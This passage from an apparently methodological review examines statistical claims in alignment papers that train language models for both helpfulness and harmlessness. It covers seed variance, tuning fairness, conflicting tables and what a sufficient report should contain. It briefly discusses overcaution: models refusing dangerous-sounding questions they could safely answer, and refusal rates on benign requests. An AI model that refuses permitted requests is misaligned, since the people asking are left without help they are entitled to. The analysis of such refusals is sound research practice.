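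The table also conflicts with the rest of the paper. PD-DPO with a fixed weight of 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, with the same scorers and test set. Both scores are far better than those of the adaptive version at 1.495, yet the text describes the adaptive version as clearly superior. One of the tables probably contains an error. If the numbers are right, the chosen model's average cost on the test prompts was 3.0, about twice its training threshold, although training used a different cost model. Du and colleagues do not discuss whether the model met the threshold.

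LambdaMix has the most informative sweep of the five. Karouzos and Aletras evaluated 11 mixtures of the two adapters and tested each competing steerable method with the same 11 preferences. On one 9-billion-parameter base model, changing the preference moved LambdaMix's helpfulness score by 1.9 and its harmlessness score by 2.0. The scores of the most responsive competing method moved by only 0.3 and 0.4. Karouzos and Aletras also counted how often a score moved the wrong way when its weight increased, which happened once for helpfulness and never for harmlessness.

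On two of the four base models, at least one LambdaMix mixture dominated every rival setting. On the 9-billion model, a single mixture dominated them all, scoring 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness. The best rival scores were 5.439 and 8.488, from two different methods. This is nearly enough to support a claim of dominance, but the leads are only 0.06 and 0.13, and the discussion gives no standard errors, so it is unclear whether a new training run would preserve them. The leads over separately trained specialist models are larger. With equal weights on the two aims, LambdaMix scored 5.586 and 8.487, compared with 5.040 and 7.747 for the better specialist.

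LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume than every steerable or merged rival on all four base models, as claimed in the summary. On Olmo 3 7B, however, HoE had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix. The claim doesn't cover HoE, which chooses between trained adapters and is neither steerable nor merged.

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of BSO's safety penalty and six of another constant, giving 13 distinct settings because one appears in both lists. They report the best setting and do not mention using separate prompts to choose it, so selection may have inflated its scores. More seriously, the paper describes no similar search for the competing methods, although the team could have tried the same eight values for SafeDPO's safety margin.

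### Is joint improvement plausible?

In the earlier study of tool-using agents, training for both aims together only gave another point on the trade-off line ($R^2 = 0.77$), which is a reason for caution about outward shifts of the frontier. Some models will fall above such a line by chance. Among 20 equally good configurations, the highest would on average be almost two standard deviations of the scatter above it. When a paper introduces a new objective and plots one model above its rivals, the difference may be due to chance alone.

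OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that safe-completion training made models more helpful and also safer, especially on requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses. This training rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy, whereas earlier training taught it either to comply fully or to refuse. The researchers found these improvements both in controlled experiments and when they compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the earlier model o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training.

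The two findings are compatible. If a model refuses a question about a dangerous chemical when it could safely give a general explanation, training it to give that explanation can raise its helpfulness score without lowering its harmlessness score. Once a model already gives the best safe answer to most questions, further gains in helpfulness are more likely to make it less safe. A claim of joint improvement is therefore more credible when the researchers can identify the kind of answer that changed.

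### When a large gap is enough

Researchers could object that training every model five times is too expensive, and some improvements are large enough to be clear without elaborate statistics. In the study of 150 safety-trained models, the standard deviation between post-training seeds was 2.1 points. If the spread is similar for OrthAlign, MODPO and Knots, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points. OrthAlign's 38.6-point lead over MODPO in harmless answers is 13 times as large, so no reasonable test would overturn it. Its 2.6-point lead over Knots is less than one standard deviation, so one more run of each could easily reverse it.

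A large gap on one score is also not evidence about the other. Claims about a trade-off usually combine a large gain on one score with a small loss, or no visible change, on the other. The gain may need no test, but the claim that the other score is "no worse" still needs a margin and a bound. For Swiss-Knife, the gain in quality is clear, but the loss of safety needs testing.

A large gap between methods can also come from an unfair comparison. Du and colleagues trained PD-DPO with a learning rate 30 times that of SafeDPO. They kept SafeDPO's published settings but left out its extra fine-tuning stage so that both methods started from the same model. This was a reasonable attempt at fairness, but if the learning rate was too low for the new starting point, SafeDPO would do badly with every seed, and repeating the runs would only make a misleading gap look more certain.

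Whether repeated runs require too much compute depends on the size of the model. BSO took about 20 minutes per run on the smaller model and 45 on the larger, using one GPU. If every method were equally fast, running each of the BSO paper's five methods with five seeds on both models would take about 27 hours. Comparing two objectives on both models, with eight settings each and five seeds per setting, would take less than four days. The study of DPO variants included 100 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so some research groups can run experiments of this size.

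Five full repeats may be infeasible for a 27-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, or for a commercial model like GPT-5. Researchers can then repeat the comparison on a smaller model to estimate the spread between runs, or retrain only the two closest competitors. They can also make the narrower claim that one finished model is safer and more helpful than another, which requires only enough prompts and a fair judge. This is the relevant claim for someone choosing between the two models.

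The defence therefore holds when the gap is several times the plausible spread between runs, the gap appears on both scores, and both methods were tuned comparably. It doesn't cover leads as small as 0.06 and 0.13 without an estimate of that spread.

### What a sufficient report contains

Most of the missing information would fit in one table with a row for each harm limit, plus a file of scores for individual prompts. A reader needs the following to check a claim about two frontiers:

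- **Both scores for every model**, in their original units. Harm should also appear as a count, such as 62 harmful answers to 520 requests, so that readers can calculate their own bounds. An average or harmonic mean can accompany the two scores but cannot replace them.
- **Every setting trained for either objective**, including the ones the team rejected, with learning rates, the amount of training and the prompts used to choose between settings.
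- **Paired differences at each harm limit**, with lower and upper bounds, the number of training runs and the differences for the individual pairs. The report should say whether the bounds cover new training runs, new prompts or both.
- **The non-inferiority margin**, the reason for it and the date on which the team fixed it.
- **The family of tests**, meaning every comparison that could have produced the headline, and the correction applied to it.
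- **Infeasible cases**: which limits neither objective met, which only one met, and whether the evidence shows that the models exceeded the limit or was too weak to decide. If the comparison uses a backup model at such a limit, the report should name it.
- **Refusal rates**, with separate figures for harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound risky, and the number of answers that the judge did not score.
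- **The judge's full instructions**, since two judges can mean opposite things by "helpful". The papers on BSO, PD-DPO and OrthAlign already print theirs.
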